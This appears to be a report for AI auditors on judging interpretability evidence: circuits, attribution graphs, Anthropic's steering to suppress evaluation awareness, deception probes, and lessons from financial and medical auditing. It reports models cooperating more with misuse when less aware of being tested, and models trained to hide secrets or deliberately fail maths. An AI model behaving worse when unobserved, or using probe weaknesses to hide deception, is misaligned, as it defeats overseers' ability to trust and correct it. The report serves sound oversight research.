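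The corrupted prompt determines what the patch can restore. If the two prompts differ only in "test" and "live", a high score is evidence about that difference. But if the corrupted prompt is about something else entirely, an activation that carries only the topic of files could score just as well. The corrupted prompt also sets the baseline for recovery. If a milder change lowered the logit difference only to 1.0, and the patch again brought it to 2.0, recovery would be 0.5.

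When researchers ablate part of a model, they can set it to zero, use its average value, or use its value from another prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. A small Qwen model chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This looks like good evidence that the selected neurons help the model recall the right city.

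But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular country. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, because the model barely depended on them. A supposed "test awareness" component could likewise be something the model needs for every coding task, so an auditor should ask what happens when researchers replace its value with one from a similar task instead of zero.

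### How attribution graphs describe a circuit

Patching one part at a time is slow and does not give a readable account of how the parts work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method that produces such an account, called an attribution graph, for a single prompt.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which learns a dictionary of sparse features, like an SAE, but uses them to predict the MLPs' outputs. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which uses features that people can label in place of neurons, most of which people can't label.

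The replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the transcoder's error there. They also copy the original's attention patterns. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original, though *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input. The error terms guarantee this match, so an auditor should not count it as evidence for the explanation.

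The graph links input tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a* is how active feature *s* is on this prompt and *w* is how strongly it feeds into feature *t*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

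In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

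A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The second result is especially convincing because damage to the model might stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. They had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

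### What an auditor should see before accepting a circuit

Researchers use two scores for how much of the computation a graph captures. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of the influence on each node that does not come from error terms, averaged across nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through no error terms. On 100 prompts, the paper's best transcoder scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because errors build up along a path. If features account for 80% of the influence at each of two steps, they account for 64% across both.

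Pruning lowers these scores further. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The diagrams that readers see are often simpler still, and the researchers chose not to score them because they leave out parts that are necessary but obvious. A lab should report the score for the graph it bases its claim on and say what it left out of the diagram.

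Some gaps affect the cases an auditor cares about. The graphs take attention as given, so they do not explain why the model draws on one token rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option's position in the list but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. In another case, the model refused a request for malware in which the request itself was written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes on that text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

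A graph can also be complete but unfaithful, meaning that the replacement model reaches the same answer as the original model by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with known workings. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. The usual penalty for using many features can encourage this. In the file-deletion case, such a graph might link the prompt directly to the cautious action and omit the step in which the model recognises a test.

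The main way to check whether a circuit graph is faithful is to intervene on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the measured effects on other features with the influences in their graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well over a few layers and much worse over many. Some of the agreement in such experiments is automatic, because the method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

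Finally, a graph covers one prompt, and a lab may have tried many. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. Even a simple mechanism may not be recognisable on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. An auditor who wants to know how a model generally behaves should ask for the same interventions on prompts that were not used to build the explanation.

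Neuronpedia reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for models with public weights and reproduced many of the original findings. But Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on it to show that a model is safe. They write that in a safety case, finding no problem would probably justify only a "very modest update", because the method could easily have missed one.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a graph to support a suitably narrow claim, that the model had memorised a wrong answer in one training transcript. The model kept working out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 and then writing 48. The claim rests on three kinds of evidence. Anthropic traced the 48 to a feature for saying that number, which was already active while the model read the problem. A tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model had recognised a familiar problem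 with 48 as its standard answer. The training data had indeed rewarded 48 by mistake.

### When different circuits explain the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass these checks. Researchers have mostly studied this on small models and simple tasks. One popular task is completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna".

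Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does this task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. When they switched off the rest of the model, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either.

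This proves that each circuit is sufficient, but not that the intact model uses both. When the researchers removed one circuit and kept everything else, including over 90% of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance, so the other circuit is not simply a backup. With so many connections to choose from, the search may have assembled circuits that can do the task but don't play separate roles in normal use.

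Bayat Makou and colleagues found that differences between circuits can be superficial. They extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using rare tokens for some circuits and common ones for others. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The researchers' tests did find a real difference in small models they had trained to follow two different rules.

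They also point out that many studies score circuits leniently, by keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components instead of only the connections the circuit lists. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An auditor should therefore check that a lab tested the circuit it describes and not a much larger one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same explanation. Mahale searched GPT-2 for circuits for the task with the two names, using 15,840 combinations of settings from earlier research, such as the measure and the ablation method. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. Just under half of the combinations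 produced a circuit, and two statements chosen at random from these disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers.

The choice of measure mattered most, but fixing it reduced disagreement only to 59%. Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, statements disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits did contain some information. The headline figure also gives a lot of weight to poor circuits. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest were right only about half the time, so a careful lab would presumably discard them. Mahale's proposed remedy would still be useful. The lab would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend and report what share of them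 support its claim.

Yavuz found similar alternatives inside a single group of neurons. The experiment followed a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions that require two steps. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the first step made the models begin with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases, while copying the values of random neurons never did. But the full 12 were rarely needed. In 17 of the 28 cases where they reversed the model's preference, two subsets of the 12 that shared no neurons could each do so alone. Copying in values from an unrelated question also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model.

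These results weaken the claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism behind a behaviour, but not more modest claims, such as that a part of the model influences the behaviour. They matter most if a lab wants to act on the stronger claim. For example, disabling or monitoring only one circuit for deception would provide little protection if the model could deceive people by another route.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness

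Steering requires only a direction in the activations, not a circuit. Anthropic has used steering to check whether its models would behave worse if they were less aware of being tested.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built directions from pairs of prompts. For instance, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first gives a direction *v*, which the researchers then suppressed at every layer:

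$$a'=a-0.1\,v$$

The researchers scaled *v* so that a strength of 1 matched the size of an average activation in the middle layer. They could raise the strength to only about 0.1 before the model began to produce garbled or otherwise unusual text. They then repeated their automated audits, in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and scores its behaviour. Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on Mythos Preview.

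| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Directions suppressed | Four, including testing versus conversation and fiction versus reality | Three: awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed |
| Change in misaligned behaviour overall | Moderate increase for testing versus conversation, much smaller for the others | Moderate increase for all three |
| Largest increases | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Cooperation with misuse |
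| Rate after steering | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Control | Directions from neutral sentences, with much smaller effects | Directions from neutral sentences, with smaller or non-significant effects |

The fourth row compares against other models' unsteered behaviour. Anthropic presents the exact rates only in charts and calls the increases "modest" in its summaries. For Mythos Preview, it also writes that "the other" awareness directions had smaller or non-significant effects, which is hard to reconcile with an increase for all three. An auditor would need the underlying numbers to resolve this.

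The increases were limited to certain behaviours. In separate tests of whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or use blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every direction. In Mythos Preview, scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

### Rival explanations for the increase

The simplest interpretation is that the models behaved worse because they were less aware of being tested. If so, ordinary tests make them look somewhat safer than they are. But steering could have worsened their behavior through some other effect.

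Steering might have damaged the model in general. Anthropic's controls make this less likely, since steering it in neutral directions had much less effect. Opus 4.6 also did equally well on two sets of biology questions with and without steering. Neither check is conclusive. A model's ability to recognise a harmful request might be easier to disrupt than its knowledge of biology. And a direction derived from sentences about trains may disturb little that matters for safety, much as Yavuz's random neurons had little effect on the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter control for interventions on features, which uses the same number of features from the same layers so that only the concept differs. The equivalent for steering would be a direction of the same strength for some other feature of a conversation, such as its formality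 or whether the user is an expert.

Chance is a less plausible alternative explanation. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic charted four directions against four kinds of behaviour, and with a 5% threshold, about one of those 16 comparisons would pass by chance. But the same kind of behaviour increased most in both models, even though Anthropic built the directions differently.

A more serious possibility is that the direction represents more than awareness of tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. It may flag a request as suspicious, treat it as a possible test, and refuse. Suppressing the direction would then make the model cooperate more with harmful requests from real users too, so the increase in cooperation would not show that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. The results fit this explanation fairly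 well, because cooperation with misuse rose while sabotage and blackmail did not.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be so difficult to test. Researchers could collect harmful requests that the model shows no sign of taking for a test, then suppress the same direction as the model answers them. If cooperation rose just as much, the direction would have to affect something other than test awareness. They could also use only harmless requests to look for a direction that separates tests from real use, so that the direction doesn't reflect suspicion of the user.

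Steering did not completely remove Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. The model almost stopped mentioning the test, but unstated awareness remained fairly common. Anthropic measured unstated awareness with the same kind of 50-token rule as in its NLA study, so rare errors may have inflated the rate. Still, the near-zero blackmail rates cannot show how the model would behave if it had no suspicion at all.

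Evidence from a different kind of intervention would help because it would have different weaknesses. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning, and their results support the general idea that awareness can affect behaviour. However, o3 comes from a different company than the two Claude models, and the experiment tested a different kind of misbehaviour. An auditor can reasonably conclude that the suppressed directions influence the Claude models' cooperation with misuse, but the experiments do not establish how much worse either model would behave in real use.

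### What to ask about circuits and interventions

| Question for the lab | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What did you put in place of the part you removed? | Only zeros. The model may have needed a constant signal that has nothing to do with the claim. |
| Does the result hold with another corrupted prompt and another measure? | The lab tried one combination, or reports only the best. |
| Which controls did you use? | Random parts or directions that the model hardly uses, with nothing comparable in importance. |
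| How much influence passes through error terms in the graph you rely on? | The lab gives a score only for the graph before pruning. |
| On how many prompts did you try this, and on how many did it work? | The lab counted only the successes, or tested only the prompt it used to build the explanation. |
| Did you look for other circuits that do the same thing? | No, although the lab claims that disabling this one removes the behaviour. |
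| Which directions and strengths did you try, including those with no effect? | The lab reports one direction at one strength. |
| Did steering affect anything besides the property you named? | The lab checked general knowledge but not the ability to recognise harmful requests. |
| How much of the property was left after steering? | The model stopped mentioning tests, and nobody checked for unstated awareness. |

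## How financial auditing handles evidence the auditor cannot judge alone

An auditor can ask a lab the right questions about its circuits and steering experiments and still lack the expertise to judge some of the answers. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, but the accounts may depend on how much oil lies under a field or how long retired employees will live. Few accountants can estimate either, so their professional rules set out what to check when they rely on a specialist's estimate.

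### How auditors qualify

In the US, states license certified public accountants. Candidates typically must complete a university education that includes accounting, pass a national exam, and work for a year or two under a licensed accountant. To keep the licence, accountants must continue their training, commonly for about 40 hours a year. EU law requires at least three years of practical training, two-thirds of it with an approved auditor or audit firm. The exam tests knowledge of the rules, and supervised practice teaches candidates to apply them to a real client while someone more experienced reviews their work.

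Auditors use specialists for work they are not qualified to do themselves, such as calculating pension liabilities. ISA 620, the international standard on using specialists, calls them experts. The UK version, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019), makes the auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor does not have to be able to do the expert's work, but must understand the field well enough to define the expert's task and evaluate the result. That includes knowing the field's specialties, the professional standards that apply, the assumptions and methods experts use, and the sources of their data. Auditors can learn this from courses, earlier audits or conversations with people in the field.

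### What makes evidence good enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires evidence to be reliable and relevant to the claim.

The relevance of evidence depends on which kind of error the auditor is looking for. To test whether a company's recorded stock exists, an auditor picks items from the records and looks for them in the warehouse. To test whether the records are complete, the auditor picks items in the warehouse and looks for them in the records, because starting from the records cannot reveal stock the company failed to record. Similarly, a lab that checks every flag from its deception probe learns how many flags are correct, but nothing about the lies the probe missed.

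Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. Auditors can also repeat a procedure the company says it carried out, which is called reperformance. By these standards, a lab's description of a steering experiment is weak evidence, its raw results are better, and the auditor's own run of the experiment is better still.

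Several other rules in AS 1105 apply to interpretability almost unchanged. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so another thousand prompts in the same format won't show that a probe responds to deception rather than to the format. An auditor who examines only unusual or important items cannot assume that the rest are similar, and likewise cannot assume that other attribution graphs resemble those researchers published because they worked. If two sources conflict, the auditor has to do more work to find out why. Anthropic's probe and verbalizer, for example, gave conflicting results about evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The standard also warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, which is similar to evaluation awareness in a model.

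### A pension estimate, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer has promised pensions to its employees. An actuary, a specialist in long-term financial risks, estimates what that promise is worth today:

$$V=\sum_t \frac{B_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *B* is the amount that the actuary expects the company to pay in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, an annual interest rate that converts future payments into today's money. Suppose the company owes a single payment of $1 billion in 20 years. With a discount rate of 5%, the obligation is worth $377 million today.

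The auditor first considers how likely the figure is to be seriously wrong and how much the audit depends on the actuary's work. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be at every later step.

Next, the auditor assesses the actuary's qualifications, experience and reputation. The experience has to be relevant, because an actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions. The auditor also asks whether the company can influence the actuary's conclusions. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) contrasts two specialists. An experienced actuary from a well-regarded firm has no other ties to the company, so the actuary's work needs less scrutiny than it otherwise would. A petroleum engineer, however, reports to the company's chief financial officer and has pay that depends largely on the company's earnings. A lab's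 interpretability researchers are more like the engineer, since they work for the company whose model they assess.

The auditor then tests the company's data. If the employee records leave out 3% of the staff, and those people have typical pensions, the estimate will be about $12 million too low, however good the actuary is. The auditor could find the omission by comparing the records with the payroll, which takes no actuarial skill.

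Assumptions require more judgement. The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, which covers estimates, requires the auditor to identify the significant assumptions, such as those that the company could easily bias or that greatly alter the result when changed slightly. The discount rate fits both descriptions. Lowering it from 5% to 4% raises the obligation from $377 million to $456 million. The auditor therefore compares the rate with market interest rates, and the actuary's assumptions about life expectancy with how long the company's pensioners have lived.

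The auditor also considers whether the method follows accounting rules and suits this pension plan. If the company knows that different methods give very different answers, the auditor must find out why it chose this one. An AI auditor could ask the same question about the settings behind Mahale's circuits, since different reasonable settings led to conflicting explanations.

The auditor does not have to redo the actuary's calculation or check every technical detail. But AS 2501 allows the auditor to develop an independent estimate, and a second actuary can help with that. If, for example, the second actuary thinks any discount rate from 4.6% to 4.9% is reasonable, the obligation would be between $384 million and $407 million. The company's figure is about $7 million below that range, and the auditor would treat that gap as an error in the accounts. The auditor can also use evidence from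 events after the date of the accounts, if it helps establish what conditions were at that date.

The auditor has to check the second actuary too. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, an auditor should not use an outside specialist who lacks sufficient skill. If the specialist has ties to the company, the auditor can do additional checks or find someone else. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) describes a new paragraph in ISA 620 that makes the international rules more explicit. For audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, auditors must not use an expert who they conclude lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. Safeguards can still reduce a threat to an expert's objectivity, which some of those consulted considered important where experts are scarce. AI auditors will probably need similar flexibility, since many of the people who can judge an NLA have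 presumably worked for a lab.

The same steps work for a deception probe:

| Step | Pension estimate | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Is the actuary qualified and free of ties to the company? | Has the researcher tested such probes before, and can the lab influence the conclusions? |
| Data | Do the employee records match the payroll? | Did the model know that the statements labelled as lies were false? |
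| Assumptions | Is the discount rate close to market rates? | Does the reported false positive rate hold for the transcripts the lab searched? |
| Method | Does the calculation follow accounting rules? | Does the probe do better than suitable controls? |
| Independent estimate | What range does a second actuary consider reasonable? | What does another team's probe find in the same transcripts? |
| Later events | Do they support the estimate? | Has the model deceived anyone since its release? |

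### How banks test their models

Bank supervisors handle technical evidence differently. Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on such models. The Federal Reserve's version was called SR 11-7. Under this approach, the bank has people who did not build its models validate them, and supervisors judge whether the bank does this properly.

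A validator examines a model's design and assumptions, compares its predictions with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as conditions change. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default. If 45 do, that is far too many for chance to explain, assuming the borrowers default independently. The validator then has to work out whether the model is wrong or a recession has hit many borrowers at once.

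Because finding a fault achieves little if the bank ignores it, the guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them, and the influence to get them fixed. This is a demanding standard for AI auditors. METR had the expertise to question Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 and published its doubts, but it had no authority to make Anthropic change anything.

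The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and its three requirements, but puts the rigour of a validation ahead of where the validators sit in the organisation. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

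The new guidance also mentions "interpretability measures" as a practical way to assess some models whose theoretical basis is hard to evaluate. For a credit model, that could mean measuring how much each input affects the score. The guidance excludes generative AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover how banks should judge a probe or an SAE from a language model. The agencies said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

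### How often auditors fall short

PCAOB inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits for serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor did not have enough good evidence for the opinion. They found such deficiencies in 26% of the audits they inspected at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Across all the firms inspected, the rate fell from 46% to 39% over the same period, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

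These rates do not show how many accounts were wrong. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts contain a serious error. For example, an auditor can accept an untested pension estimate that happens to be right. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates may not represent all audits.

In 2025, the Big Four's rate dropped to 8%. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports rates from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was even higher, at 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

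The Big Four may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a drop this large would be very unlikely by chance, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post argues that leniency is the likelier explanation but calls this speculative because the inspection process is confidential. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions also fell, from 51 to 37 in 2025, and that penalties halved. This is consistent with a more lenient regulator but does not show that inspectors overlooked deficiencies.

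Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to oversee AI auditors. If it published deficiency rates, readers would face the same ambiguity unless an outsider could check a sample of its inspections.

Inspectors have also repeatedly found problems with how auditors use specialists, although the PCAOB does not publish how often these occur. Some auditors filed a specialist's report and did nothing else with it. Others failed to bring in a specialist when they needed one. Some checked the financial data and looked at the specialist's main assumptions but never tested other data from the company, such as employee records for a pension estimate or geological data for an oil field. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* lists insurance reserves, which usually depend on actuaries, among the areas where EY fell short in 2025.

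Most of these mistakes did not involve difficult technical questions. An auditor can notice that nobody has tested the employee records without being an actuary. Part of the cause may be psychological. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on the company's own estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor of an AI lab could reduce this risk by writing down what a sound result would look like before reading the lab's figures.

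### Whether examiners become too close to banks

Large US banks have supervisory teams that monitor them all year, and some examiners have worked in the banks' offices. Anthropic likened METR's embedded team to these resident examiners, so it matters whether such examiners stay independent.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report, based on staff interviews, described examiners who deferred to banks and were reluctant to speak up. Beim also criticised the Fed's culture, in which people avoided disagreeing with their superiors. The interviews are a serious warning, but they cannot show how often deference changed a decision, or whether examiners deferred because they worked at the banks they supervised.

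A larger study, published in 2014 by Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues, compared federal and state supervisors who take turns, by rule, examining the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient. The researchers linked state supervisors' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that it came from hopes of jobs at the banks. The study is good evidence that examiners can apply the same rules differently depending on whom they answer to, but it does not compare examiners who work inside banks with those who work outside.

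Evidence on how the choice of auditor affects reporting comes from pollution auditing. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

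Companies still largely choose their own financial auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including the audit of company accounts. It describes auditors chosen by their clients as flexible but inclined to be lenient so that clients will choose them again, and recommends that public bodies be directly involved in white-box evaluations of advanced AI. The paper bases its ratings of different kinds of auditor on earlier research and does not measure how well each regime works. Still, a lab that can end evaluators' access has similar leverage over them, even if it doesn't pay them.

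### Where the comparison with interpretability breaks down

Financial auditing has settled standards for what a figure should measure. Accounting rules define a pension obligation, for example, so two auditors who disagree about its size are still estimating the same quantity. AI labs and auditors have no agreed definition of evaluation awareness, so another team could reasonably have left out some of the explanations that Anthropic's NLA study counted.

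Financial auditors also know the common ways accounts go wrong, such as recording sales too early or leaving out debts, and have tests to catch them. Researchers have identified some common errors in interpretability, but they keep introducing new tools, and each may have errors that nobody has found yet. For example, an auditor would not have learned from a checklist for linear probes that an NLA might invent details.

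Actuaries also get regular feedback, because they can compare the number of pensioners they expected to die in a year with the number who did. A lab that finds no hidden goal in a model may never learn whether it was right, and if it was wrong, the first clear sign might be serious harm. Planted problems are a partial substitute for this feedback, though a goal that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

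A model can change in response to how it is measured if developers train it against a probe, whereas pension obligations do not change in response to how actuaries measure them. Evidence that was sound for one version of a model may therefore not be sound for the next.

These differences mean that AI auditors can borrow the steps from financial auditing but not the criteria for passing them. A financial auditor can justify calling an actuary's method appropriate by pointing to accounting rules and other actuaries' practice. An AI auditor who calls a lab's probe appropriate must state which controls it had to pass, what error rates were acceptable and which planted problems it had to find, and defend those choices.

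## How medical regulation and training teach people to judge tests

Published medical criteria for judging tests could help an auditor who has to defend a verdict on a probe. A doctor who reads about a new cancer scan needs to know whether the reported error rates would hold for their own patients. Similarly, an auditor needs to know whether a deception probe's reported error rates would hold for the transcripts a lab searched with it.

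### What doctors look for in a study of a test

A diagnostic study compares a test with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. For a breast scan, this might be a biopsy for women with a positive scan and later follow-up for the others. The comparison gives the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. Doctors also need the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. This share falls when the disease is rare, and the same happens with a probe's flags when what it is meant to detect is rare.

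A test's sensitivity depends on who takes part in the study, because severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease. Doctors call the resulting error spectrum bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found it in research on police officers who assess whether people have taken drugs. In a laboratory study, officers did worse with people on lower doses, but the highlighted accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. Two other studies included only drivers whom police had already arrested for impaired driving. Lies that a model tells because its system prompt instructs it to may be like high doses, and a probe that detects them may miss subtler lies.

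Researchers can introduce the same bias by recruiting known patients and healthy volunteers separately, which is called a case-control design. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated performance about threefold. The review measured performance with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 81. If that were overstated threefold, the true ratio would be 27, which corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. Many probe studies resemble case-control studies because they compare clear lies with clearly honest replies and leave out ambiguous cases.

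Blinding is another safeguard. The person who interprets a scan should not know the biopsy result, and the pathologist should not know the scan result, since either could sway an uncertain judgement. A probe's score comes from a formula, so blinding matters more for whoever labels the transcripts. If labellers see the score before deciding whether a reply was a lie, they may agree with the probe too often. A language model that grades NLA explanations can also be biased if its prompt reveals which explanations came from tests.

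### A probe study read as a diagnostic study

Reviewers can check for these problems with QUADAS, a tool for assessing studies of diagnostic accuracy. The University of Bristol recommends the current version, QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question. They then judge each accuracy estimate separately, since one study can contain both good and poor estimates. They assess each estimate's risk of bias in four domains: the participants, the index test (the test under study), the target condition (what the test should detect, and how researchers confirmed it) and the analysis. For the first three, they also ask whether the estimate applies to their question.

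The tool's questions were written for medical tests, but they also apply to the probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads a model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?". The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on models trained to hide something. An auditor might want to know how well it would detect a frontier model lying about its own behaviour. An ideal trial would take a random sample of that model's answers, run the probe with a threshold fixed in advance, and independently establish which answers were lies. The table compares the 0.65 estimate with that ideal.

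| Domain | What the researchers did | A reviewer's likely judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | They trained 13 versions of two closely related models, excluded another that did not lie consistently, and compared questions about each secret with similar harmless questions. | High risk of bias, and doubtful relevance to frontier models |
| Index test | They set the threshold on ordinary instructions and tuned the probe on separate data. | Low risk of bias |
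| Target condition | They relied mainly on the models' written reasoning as evidence that the models knew what they denied. | High risk of bias |
| Analysis | They reported the median across the 13 models. | Low risk of bias, but an imprecise estimate, because there were only seven kinds of secret |

The target condition is the hardest to judge. Cooney and colleagues had trained the models on reasoning that stated the secret, so a model could repeat that reasoning without the secret affecting anything else it did. They therefore tested some of the models on new tasks, which gave better evidence than the written reasoning alone. In one task, they asked a model that supposedly believed the user was a woman to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the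 other. Models trained to fail maths questions reasoned about failing on 94% of new questions.

However, a model that writes its secret in its reasoning may be unusually easy to catch. The researchers also had a language model read the reasoning and judge whether the tested model had lied. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, partly because the researchers had built the tested models so that their secrets were visible in their reasoning. Doctors call this incorporation bias, where the test under study also helps establish the right answer. The probe is less affected because it doesn't read the text.

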